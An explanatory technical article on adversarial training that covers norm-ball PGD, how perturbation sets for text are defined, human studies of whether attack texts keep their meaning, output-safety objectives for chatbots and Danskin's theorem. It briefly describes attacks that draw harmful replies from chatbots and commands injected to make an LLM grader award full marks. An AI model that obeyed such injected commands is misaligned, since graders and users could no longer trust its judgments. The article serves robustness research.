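# Adversarial training when the perturbation set is not a norm ball: semantic changes, paraphrases and text edits

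## The min-max problem and the role of the uncertainty set

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input. For each training example, a search procedure looks for the altered version on which the model does worst, and the model then learns from that version. The method was developed mainly for image classifiers. Around 2014, researchers found that changes too small for a person to see could flip a neural network's answer, and they named such inputs adversarial examples. Language models face other kinds of change, such as a synonym, a typing error, a reworded question or a paragraph inserted into a document. Adversarial training requires specifying which changes the adversary may make, and most of what follows is about that choice.

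The min-max formulation comes from robust optimisation, which predates the current interest in neural networks. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) describes a decision-maker who does not know some of the numbers in a problem, so she chooses a set of values they might take and picks the best decision that works for every value in the set. In the paper's opening example, an investor divides one unit of wealth between ten risky assets and cash. Requiring a low probability of loss leads to an NP-hard problem, meaning one for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on all instances. Requiring no loss for any returns in a chosen set leads to a far easier problem. Solving 600 of these robust problems took a bit under ten minutes, while solving eight instances of the probabilistic version took about 5.2 hours.

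The results differed across the three shapes of set tested. One set lets each asset's return drop within an interval but caps the total drop. It gave rather cautious portfolios on the original data, and its results hardly changed when the returns were perturbed by up to 2%. The other two sets did better on the original data but worsened more under the perturbation. As a rough rule, a larger set lowers both the chance of loss and the expected return. A badly chosen set can also make an easy problem intractable.

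### The objective

Adversarial training puts the model's parameters where the investor's decision was, and altered inputs where the uncertain returns were:

min over θ of E [ max over x′ in U(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here θ are the model's parameters, and (x, y) is an input with its correct label, drawn from the data distribution. E is the average over that distribution. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse; for classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. U(x) is the uncertainty set, which contains every altered input x′ that the adversary may substitute for x. The inner maximisation searches for the x′ with the highest loss while the model is held fixed, and the outer minimisation adjusts θ to lower that loss. The quantity being minimised, the expected worst loss, is the robust risk. If U(x) contains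 only x, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

The objective uses the same label y for every x′ in U(x), which assumes that every x′ should have the same label as x.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) centres its work on neural networks on this formulation and traces such problems back to the statistician Abraham Wald. It treats the inner problem as the attacker's and the outer problem as the defender's. If the loss is small at every member of U(x), no permitted change can fool the model on that input, but this guarantee doesn't cover changes outside U(x). For example, Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy drops sharply soon after the changes exceed 0.3. Enlarging U(x) can only raise the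 inner maximum, so a wider guarantee makes the training problem harder.

The objective does not require U(x) to be small, or even to have a notion of distance. In *Adversarial Examples*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) point out that early attacks on spam filters could change every character of an e-mail, whereas the later literature would allow perhaps a few changes. In their 2018 tutorial slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter list small norm-bounded changes, rotations, shifts and whatever else the reader needs as possible choices of U(x), and call the choice "an important question (that we put aside)".

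### The standard loop for images

A norm ball is the set of all inputs whose difference from x has at most a fixed size under some norm, a norm being a measure of the length of a vector. Mądry and colleagues used the L-infinity norm, which measures the largest change to any coordinate. Their U(x) therefore holds every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a radius ε. Training repeats the following steps for each batch of images:

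1. Start from a random point in the ball around each image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Project back into the ball: wherever a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, reset it to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Take one ordinary gradient step on θ to lower the loss at the altered images.

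Steps 1 to 4 are called projected gradient descent (PGD), although they perform gradient ascent on the loss. On MNIST, the paper used 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, it used 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, a radius usually written 8/255. Step 5 holds the altered image fixed while updating θ, and Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which this is valid.

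Seven steps of PGD are not guaranteed to find the worst image in the ball, because the loss can have many separate peaks. The evidence for PGD is experimental. The paper reports restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were tightly clustered, without outliers. The paper acknowledges that isolated higher peaks may still exist, though gradient methods seem unlikely to find them.

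A weak search can ruin the training. In the same paper, a network trained at a large radius with a single large gradient step instead of PGD overfitted to the narrow range of examples that step produces and showed no robustness to PGD. Faster searches have improved a good deal since. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a fast method that otherwise collapsed in about half of its runs, and reports 50.45% accuracy under strong attack on CIFAR-10 with no collapse in four runs. Only multi-step PGD training did better in its comparison, and it took several times as much computation.

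### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation can be found without a search. Let the score be w·x, let the label y be +1 or −1, and call y(w·x) the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. Suppose the adversary may move each coordinate of x by at most e. Each coordinate contributes to the score separately, so the worst choice is to move every coordinate by the full e in the direction that lowers the margin. The margin then falls by e times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

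With w = (2, −1) and e = 0.1, an input x = (1, 1) with label +1 has a score of 2 − 1 = 1. The adversary lowers the first coordinate and raises the second, which gives x′ = (0.9, 1.1) and a score of 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7. The margin drops by 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, the largest drop possible within the square. Any input with a margin below 0.3 therefore has a misclassified point in the square around it.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why adversarial examples exist. If each of n coordinates can move by at most e, and the average absolute weight is m, the score can move by e·m·n, which grows with the number of coordinates. A linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error once the adversary could move each pixel by 0.25.

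Random changes do far less harm than adversarial changes of the same size, because their effects on the score mostly cancel. Training on them also adds little robustness. On MNIST, a small neural network had 89.4% error on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step. Training with random noise of plus or minus e on each pixel reduced the error to 86.2%, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. This is the practical argument for putting a maximum inside the objective, even though an average would be easier.

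For a linear model, the maximum has a closed form. In logistic regression, the worst-case loss is log(1 + exp(e·‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))), where b is a constant added to the score and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. (Goodfellow and colleagues' printed version also multiplies the penalty by y, which is correct only for y = +1.) This resembles L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss, but here the penalty is inside the loss function, so its effect shrinks for examples that the model already classifies with a comfortable margin.

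The penalty depends on the set. If the adversary has a Euclidean ball of radius 0.1, the penalty for the same w is 0.1 × √5, or about 0.22. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) states that, for linear classifiers in general, training penalises the dual norm of the weights, which is the L1 norm for an L-infinity ball and the Euclidean norm for a Euclidean one. Ribeiro (2023) notes in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that the whole min-max problem is convex for linear regression, so any local minimum is a global one. For deep networks, there is no such closed form and the problem is not convex, even when the set is a norm ball.

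### What the ball supplied

In image research, the norm ball is a continuous convex set that is easy to project onto. Gradients with respect to the input are useful, and researchers can fairly presume that the label stays the same within the ball. A set of sentences is not continuous and is harder to project onto. Gradients are available only in a weakened form, and researchers have to justify separately the assumption that the label stays the same.

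In a convex set, the straight line between any two members stays inside the set, so a search can move gradually from one image to another. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no sentence lies a tenth of the way from "the film was good" to "the film was fine". The model represents each token by a vector, its embedding, and a search can reach points between these vectors. Such a point usually matches no token, so a worst case found there cannot be typed. If U(x) is finite and has only a few members, a computer can find the exact maximum by trying them all. The set is rarely that small, since five options at each of twenty positions already make about 95 trillion sentences.

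Projecting an image onto the L-infinity ball takes one comparison per pixel, but finding the nearest permitted sentence requires a search. If a permitted sentence must keep the original meaning, a person or a program has to judge each candidate.

Gradients are a less reliable guide to adversarial examples for text than for images. An image search takes small steps, and Mądry and colleagues observed that over a small ball the loss is often close enough to linear that even one step does well. A text model still has a gradient with respect to the embeddings, but replacing a word means jumping from one embedding to another, and the gradient only describes how the loss changes nearby. It can suggest which swaps to try, but those suggestions may be wrong.

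The least clear-cut part of the image case is the assumption that a perturbation leaves the label unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an 8-bit image discards all differences below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to them. The usual CIFAR-10 radius is 8/255, which is too large for this argument, so the remaining justification is that the altered pictures look the same to people. At a large enough radius, this fails too. An adversary who may shift every pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture into a plain grey square. Mądry and colleagues used this to dismiss an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, which was based on only a one-step attack.

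Text has no comparable radius within which every edit preserves the label. Inserting "not" can reverse a review's verdict, while rewording the whole review may not change it. Since the objective holds the label y fixed, including the reversed review in U(x) trains the model to misclassify it.

### Measures of success

True worst-case accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model is right on every member of U(x). It can rarely be computed. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) recall in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that the exact check is NP-hard even for a neural network and an L-infinity ball. Researchers therefore report two substitutes. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack, so it can overestimate worst-case accuracy. Certified accuracy can underestimate it, because it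 counts only the inputs for which a proof shows that the model is correct on every member of U(x).

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 unaltered test inputs right. An attack finds a change that causes an error on 35 of those 90, and a proof method shows that no allowed change can cause an error on another 40. Robust accuracy measured with the attack is 55%, and certified accuracy is 40%. The true robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%, because the 35 failures are real and the 40 proofs are sound. The other 15 inputs are undecided, perhaps because the attack was too weak to break them or the proof method was too crude to verify them.

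Accuracy under a single attack can overstate a model's robustness. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. To make such figures comparable, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed group of attacks, and invites outsiders to try attacks tailored to a particular defence. Ten models from its CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which *Auto-ART* (2026) picked for its own tests, range from 43.21% to 70.69% at the same radius of 8/255. These figures are only loosely comparable with the 45.8% because the attacks differ.

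These numbers should be reported with accuracy on unaltered inputs, because adversarial training usually lowers it. *VanillaBench* (2026) found a substantial drop even when comparing robust models with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar architecture.

The bounds on loss run in the opposite direction to those on accuracy. An attack that misses the worst x′ underestimates the worst-case loss, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on it. According to Melis and colleagues, certified training minimises an upper bound, which usually comes from a relaxation that replaces the exact set with a larger one that is easier to handle.

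Not all papers use these terms this way. *Stop Walking in Circles!* (2025) defines robust accuracy as the true worst-case figure and treats an attack's result as an upper bound on it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) likewise defines certified accuracy as the true share, but its method relies on random sampling, so it can only compute a lower bound that holds with high probability.

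Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which an attack obtains the unwanted output, so it depends on which cases are counted. Many authors count only inputs that the model first got right. In the example above, that gives 35 out of 90, or 39%. Subtracting this from 100% gives 61%, which is not the robust accuracy of 55%. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns about this mismatch. It also warns that its attack was bounded in the L-infinity norm and its certificate in the Euclidean norm, so the two resulting figures are not upper and lower bounds on the same quantity. For chatbots, which often have no correct label, the cases are requests that the model should refuse, and a person or another model judges whether the reply was harmful. If that judge is reliable, a low ASR means that this attack seldom worked, but a stronger attack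 may succeed more often.

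## How a neighbourhood of texts or meanings is defined

Defining a neighbourhood of texts requires a rule for which edits the adversary may make, whereas a norm ball needs only a centre, a norm and a radius. Researchers use several such rules. The example x for all of them is the sentence "the film was good", which has four words and 17 characters, counting spaces, and which a sentiment classifier should label positive.

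### Lists of substitutes

A substitution set gives each position i in the text a list S(x, i) of permitted words, which includes the original word. U(x) holds every text that takes one entry from each list:

U(x) = { x′ : x′ᵢ is in S(x, i) for every position i }

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) define a text's neighbourhood as every text that can be made by replacing any number of its words with allowed substitutes. Suppose that in a four-word sentence "film" may become "movie" or "picture", "good" may become "fine" or "great", and the other two words must stay. The neighbourhood then has 1 × 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 members, including the original.

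The size of the neighbourhood is the product of the list lengths, so it grows exponentially with the length of the text. Twenty words with eight synonyms each give 9²⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ texts, since each word can also stay unchanged. For IMDB, a collection of film reviews, Jia and colleagues report a median of 10³¹ variants per review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

Limiting the number of changes makes the set much smaller. With n positions and k alternatives at each, the number of texts with exactly j changes is C(n, j) × kʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j positions. For twenty words, eight synonyms for each and at most three changes, the total is 1 + 160 + 12,160 + 583,680 = 596,001. A computer can try all of these for one input, but doing so for every example at every training step is impractical.

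Jia and colleagues built each word's list of allowed substitutes from up to eight of its nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors that keeps antonyms far apart, and dropped candidates that made the text much less probable under a language model. They borrowed these rules from an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which recomputed the lists after every swap. Recomputing lets the text drift, since "good" may become "fine" and then "thin", although "thin" was never on the list for "good". Jia and colleagues objected that the resulting set of texts is hard to define, because one swap can change which others are allowed.

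### Edit-distance balls

The closest relative of the norm ball is the set of all strings within a given edit distance of x:

U(x) = { x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ k }

Here d is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into the other. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples "Helo" and "Hallo", which are at distance 1 from "Hello", and "Haloo", which is at distance 2.

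For k = 1, a string of n characters over an alphabet of q symbols has n(q − 1) replacements, n(q − 1) + q distinct insertions and at most n distinct deletions. The neighbourhood also includes the string itself. With 100 characters and 27 symbols (the letters and the space), it contains at most 2,600 + 2,627 + 100 + 1 = 5,328 strings. Doubled letters lower the count a little, since deleting either "o" from "good" leaves "god". "The film was good" has 928 strings within distance 1, including itself.

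Enumeration soon becomes infeasible as the radius grows. Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove an upper bound of (q + 1)ᵏ × (2(n + k) − 1)ᵏ on the number of strings, which counts some strings more than once. For the 100-character string, the bound is 5,628 at distance 1 and about 32 million at distance 2.

The same definition works with words or tokens as the symbols. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the four-word example has 269,997 texts within one edit, nearly all of them gibberish. One of them is "The film was not good", although it is four insertions away when the symbols are characters.

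Details of the rule that defines the neighbourhood can decide whether a defence works. Some defences correct typing errors before the text reaches the classifier, but are designed for an attacker who cannot, for example, insert or delete spaces. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that relaxing one such constraint could raise their attack's success rate from 0.96% to 98.09%.

### Programmed transformations

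*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) lets the user define the perturbation set with a small program. This specification is a list {(T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₘ, δₘ)}, which allows each transformation Tᵢ to be applied up to δᵢ times. Each transformation has a pattern that matches pieces of the text and a function that lists the possible replacements for each match.

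For the running example, let T₁ delete "the" or "was", and let T₂ replace "good" with "fine" or "great". If each may apply at most once, there are three options for the deletion (none, "the" or "was") and three for the last word, so U(x) has nine members, including "film was great". Allowing two deletions raises the count to 4 × 3 = 12. In general, if Tᵢ matches mᵢ pieces and has rᵢ possible replacements for each, it contributes a factor equal to the sum of C(mᵢ, j) × rᵢʲ for j from 0 to δᵢ. The size of U(x) is the product of these factors, as long as no matches overlap and no two combinations of edits produce the same string.

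Zhang and colleagues match patterns against the original text only, and each character can take part in at most one transformation. In their example, "nice" may become "pleasant", but the rule that swaps adjacent vowels can't then change the "ea" in "pleasant". This rules out the drift from "good" to "thin". They also kept their test sets small enough to enumerate, so they could report the true worst-case accuracy, which they call exhaustive accuracy.

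### Paraphrases and free text

A paraphrase set should contain every text that means the same as x, such as "it was a good movie". No list produces them all. In practice a generator G proposes rewordings and a judge J, a person or a model, scores how well each keeps the meaning:

U(x) = { x′ : G can produce x′ from x, and J(x, x′) ≥ t }

Here t is the lowest score that counts as the same meaning. In general, nobody can count the members of this set. Fifty samples from G give at most fifty members and reveal little about how many others there are. G may never produce some good rewordings, and J may accept bad ones. Two models may therefore both be "robust to paraphrase" with respect to quite different sets.

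An adversary may also leave x intact and add text to it. U(x) then contains x combined with any string s of up to m tokens, placed at the end or anywhere inside. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) mentions earlier work that changed a classifier's output for a text by adding material such as a comment below it. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ possible 20-token endings. With a chatbot, the adversary may write the whole prompt, in which case there is no original x to stay close to.

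Theory that relies on small changes does not cover this case. The PhD thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) proves a bound on a model's vulnerability only for "localized" attacks, which make small changes to the input. For all other attacks, the thesis offers a model calibrated on experiments.

### Distance and meaning

Researchers call an altered text valid if the label y still applies to it, and some also require it to keep the full meaning. A distance limit cannot guarantee validity even at the smallest radius, since changing one letter turns "the film is now good" into "the film is not good". A radius small enough to exclude such reversals would also exclude paraphrases such as "I would happily watch that movie again".

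Some edits change the meaning of a text without changing its correct label. Przybyła and colleagues describe a propaganda classifier that was 94.76% certain that a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" was propaganda. When an attack replaced "Despite" with "Given", the classifier switched to "no propaganda" with 54.65% certainty. The new word reverses the logic of the sentence, but the loaded phrase after it remains. Conversely, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, for which changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

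Many published synonym lists contain few synonyms. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined 26,600 swaps made by PWWS, an attack that takes its candidates from the lexical database WordNet. Only 20.2% of the new words were synonyms of the original in the sense it had in the sentence. Another 75.4% were synonyms of the original in a different sense, as when "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly urge it". Candidates from other methods were worse. When BERT, a language model, filled in a blanked-out word, its top 30 suggestions contained on average 0.08 synonyms in the right sense. WordNet is a strict standard, and a word missing from its lists might still fit, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

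Attacks usually filter such candidates automatically. A sentence encoder turns each text into a vector, and the attack keeps the altered text if its vector points in nearly the same direction as the original's (a cosine similarity close to 1). This similarity mostly reflects how many words the two texts share. Chiang and Lee found that replacing words with antonyms lowered it about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even replacing them with random common words left it above roughly 0.80, while many attacks set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower.

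### What human readers found

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which both replace words until a classifier errs. They showed crowd workers the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten people judged each text, and there were 100 texts for each combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues had proposed. They warn that the wording of the question matters, because people tend to call two texts "similar" when most of the words match.

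In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked workers to rate individual word swaps from four attacks, 100 per attack. The workers saw each swap within a short stretch of the surrounding text and rated it on a scale from 1 to 7.

The largest study is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023). Its 378 participants assessed more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words. The texts came from three collections of film and service reviews and were altered by nine attacks. Each participant first labelled five altered and five unaltered texts in mixed order. They gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. The alterations therefore lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points, and participants mislabelled about 11% of texts even without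 them.

Four attacks appear in both of the later studies:

| Attack | Swaps rated above "somewhat agree" that meaning survives (Hauser and colleagues) | Texts given the correct label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Meaning preserved, scale 1–4 (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 1.7 |

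The two groups used different questions and partly different texts, and their results put the attacks in the same order but at very different levels. Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. They count an attack as valid only if every swap in it is valid, and they treat the swaps as independent. If 24% of swaps are valid, a text with two swaps has a 6% chance of being valid and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. For TextFooler, this method gives about 4% valid attacks among all its successful ones. Yet participants in the later study labelled TextFooler's texts almost as accurately as unaltered ones.

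These results are compatible, because a positive review can lose much of its exact meaning and still be positive. The adversarial training objective holds only the label y fixed, so a text is usable if readers still give it that label. TextFooler's texts are mostly usable by this test, but BAE's are not, because readers labelled them only slightly more accurately than chance. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no correlation between the share of words changed and how accurately readers labelled the texts, so capping the number of swaps would not have removed the bad texts.

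Grammar is harder to measure. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants saw new errors in 40.6% of altered texts. Morris and colleagues counted errors with an automatic checker, LanguageTool, and 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more than the originals. But LanguageTool misses many errors. When Chiang and Lee deliberately put errors in an average of 4.37 verbs per text, it reported an average of 0.97. Word swaps chosen by people also add errors. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), they raised the error count in 34.7% of texts.

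Developers' checks of their own attacks tend to be smaller and more favourable. In *TF-Attack* (2024), ten crowd workers judged 93% of original IMDB reviews correctly and 87% of altered ones. In *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021), five volunteers found 77.78% of the new method's texts valid, at least ten percentage points more than for its rivals. The benchmark *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) kept an altered text only if at least four of five annotators chose the original label. On three tasks, its whole curation process discarded between 86% and 96% of candidates, averaged over attacks, though some of those may only have been ambiguous.

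The problem persists. *LBA* (2026) uses the language model GPT-4o to judge five attacks on film reviews. The attacks scored between 61% and 66% on a measure meant to detect changed meaning. GPT-4o classified 91.5% of the original reviews correctly.

Models look less fragile when the rules for U(x) are stricter. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until judges agreed on average that the meaning survived, and added the grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews, and by at least 71 percentage points on each of five datasets. They conclude that models are fairly robust to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. However, Hauser and colleagues point out that these thresholds also exclude many swaps that readers accepted. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence of how models handle the valid texts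 that the filter removed.

The choice of neighbourhood also affects training. When Morris and colleagues added 7,382 reviews altered by TextFooler to BERT's training data, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell slightly. When they instead added 825 from the stricter version, accuracy rose slightly. Neither addition made the model significantly more robust.

### Same answer, or no harmful answer

Everything above serves one kind of requirement, label invariance. A classifier f satisfies it at x if

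f(x′) = y for every x′ in U(x).

The same requirement applies to language models used as classifiers. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) counts an altered sentence x′ as adversarial only if it preserves the meaning of the original sentence x and the model misclassifies it. Checking that x′ belongs in U(x) therefore requires comparing it with x.

Developers of chatbots often want something else, which can be called output safety. Let P be a set of prompts and H a set of pairs, each made up of a prompt and a reply that would be harmful in answer to it. A model g satisfies output safety if

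(p, g(p)) is not in H for every prompt p in P.

A matching training objective is to minimise over θ the largest probability, over all p in P, that the model's reply is harmful. This objective does not use x or y, so P can contain paraphrases, nonsense and prompts unrelated to any training example. Enlarging P makes the problem harder but never assigns a wrong target to a prompt. Suppose an adversary rewrites a harmless request into a dangerous one. Under label invariance, including that pair is a specification error, because the model should answer the original and refuse the rewrite. Output safety avoids this error because it only requires that neither reply be harmful.

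Morris and colleagues describe an attack as having a goal, such as a wrong label, and constraints that tie the altered text to the original. For output safety, the goal is a harmful reply, and the altered text no longer has to keep the original's meaning. A judge is still necessary, but it assesses replies instead of comparing inputs, and its mistakes become mistakes in the training target.

A model can also satisfy output safety by refusing every request, so training needs a second term that rewards good answers to ordinary requests. Averaging this term over unaltered examples is enough unless the developer also wants the answers to stay good when users reword their questions, which is label invariance again.

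Some applications need invariance to one kind of added text but not another. Maloyan studies language models that grade other models' answers, and distinguishes attacks that insert a command to the grader from attacks that manipulate the answer's content. An inserted command to award full marks should leave the grade unchanged. Added content may be padding, or it may improve the answer and deserve a higher grade, so someone must judge which it is before including it in U(x).

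## What optimisation theory still guarantees

Adversarial training treats the altered input as fixed when it updates the parameters, even though the worst input can change whenever the parameters do. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, which does not involve norms or distances and so applies to sets of texts almost unchanged. However, the theorem requires an exact worst case, which is usually very hard to find for text.

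### Danskin's theorem for a finite set

Write φ(θ) for the worst loss on one example (x, y):

φ(θ) = max over x′ in U(x) of L(θ, x′, y)

Let M(θ) be the set of exact maximisers, meaning all the inputs in U(x) that reach this maximum. Mądry and colleagues state the theorem with two conditions. First, U(x) must be non-empty and compact, which for a set in ordinary space means closed and bounded. Second, the loss must have a gradient with respect to θ that varies continuously with both θ and x′. Then φ has a slope in every direction h:

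φ′(θ; h) = max over x′ in M(θ) of h · ∇L(θ, x′, y)

Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to θ, and φ′(θ; h) is the rate at which the worst loss changes as θ starts to move along h. If there is only one worst input, φ has an ordinary gradient equal to the gradient of the loss at that input, so it is correct to train on that input as if it were fixed.

Every finite set is compact, and the loss is automatically continuous in x′ because the texts are isolated points. The only remaining condition is that the loss on each text is smooth in θ. The finite case also has a short proof. Every text outside M(θ) has a loss below the maximum, and because there are finitely many such texts, there is a smallest gap. A small enough change in θ cannot close that gap, so only texts in M(θ) can be the worst near θ, and φ changes at the rate of whichever of their losses rises fastest.

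Substitution sets and edit-distance balls are finite, and so is any set of prompts with a maximum length. Without a length limit, there may be no worst text, because a longer one could always be slightly worse. Convex hulls of word vectors, which some methods use instead of word lists, are infinite but still compact. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) points out that sets of probability distributions may not be compact.

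The smoothness condition fails for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so have a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a more general version of the theorem that allows kinks, but this version also needs at least one exact maximiser.

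### Ties and a false corollary

Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion from the theorem that a small step against the loss gradient at any exact maximiser lowers the worst-case loss φ, if that gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises φ, whatever the learning rate.

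The error is in a change of sign. The proof takes h to be the gradient at the chosen maximiser and shows that φ′(θ; h) is at least ‖h‖², so the worst loss rises along h. The corollary requires the worst loss to fall along −h. This follows if there is only one maximiser, but if there are several, a different one may determine the slope along −h, and its loss may rise in that direction. The same argument is sound when the inner problem is a minimum, as in *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), because the slope of a minimum can't exceed the slope at the chosen input.

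Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, gives the counterexample in the talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. It has a single parameter θ, a perturbation δ between −1 and 1, and the loss θδ, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives the same loss, and choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1. The update then moves θ below zero, which raises |θ|. No other step would have reduced the worst-case loss, because θ = 0 already minimises it.

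When texts tie for the worst loss, a gradient step can also fail to reduce that loss even though another step would. Suppose texts A and B both have the worst loss, 1.0, and their gradients with respect to two parameters are (1, 0) for A and (−1, 1) for B. Stepping along −(1, 0) lowers A's loss at rate 1 but raises B's at the same rate, since (−1, 1) · (−1, 0) = 1. Stepping against B's gradient lowers B's loss at rate 2 but raises A's at rate 1, so the worst loss rises in both cases. Stepping against the average of the two gradients, (0, 0.5), leaves A's loss unchanged, so the worst loss does not fall.

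Latorre and colleagues look for the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients, the set of all their weighted averages. For A and B, these averages are α(1, 0) + (1 − α)(−1, 1) = (2α − 1, 1 − α). The squared length, 5α² − 6α + 2, is smallest at α = 0.6, where the vector is (0.2, 0.4). Its dot product with each gradient is 0.2, so stepping along −(0.2, 0.4) lowers both losses at rate 0.2. In general, if v is the shortest vector, a step along −v lowers every tied loss at a rate of at least ‖v‖². If v is zero, as in the example with |θ|, no direction lowers all the tied losses.

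Ordinary training can still make progress here over several steps. Suppose the losses are exactly linear, the step size is 0.1, and each step follows the gradient of whichever text is currently worse, starting with A:

| Step | Text followed | Loss on A | Loss on B | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
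| 4 | B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Three steps follow A and two follow B, matching the weights 0.6 and 0.4. Five steps of the same size along −(0.2, 0.4) end at the same parameters, but they reduce the worst loss at every step. The false corollary therefore causes limited harm as long as the search keeps finding the text that is currently worst, though even that does not guarantee convergence. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) treat training as a game in which each side in turn plays its best response to the other. They prove that this process may not converge even for a linear classifier, although the game has a single pure-strategy equilibrium, which is robust.

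Exact ties between different texts are probably rare, but near ties have much the same effect at ordinary step sizes. If B's loss starts at 0.99, A is the only maximiser, and a small enough step against A's gradient lowers the worst loss. But a step of 0.1 still raises B's loss to 1.09. For images, PGD finds scattered end points with similar losses, which look like near ties. The 10³¹ variants of a typical film review very likely include many near ties too.

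### What the correction achieved

Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), a method from Latorre and colleagues, runs the inner search from several starting points and computes a loss gradient at each result. It then finds the shortest weighted average of these gradients, scales it to length 1 and steps in the opposite direction. On CIFAR-10, DDi improved robustness faster than PGD training early on, in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations using the statistics of each batch). With ReLU units and batch normalisation, which are standard in image classifiers, PGD training still did better, and Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that current theory can't explain this. Mądry and colleagues had already conceded that their networks do not meet the exact assumptions of Danskin's theorem. They relied on experiments instead, and reported that the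 adversarial loss fell consistently during training.

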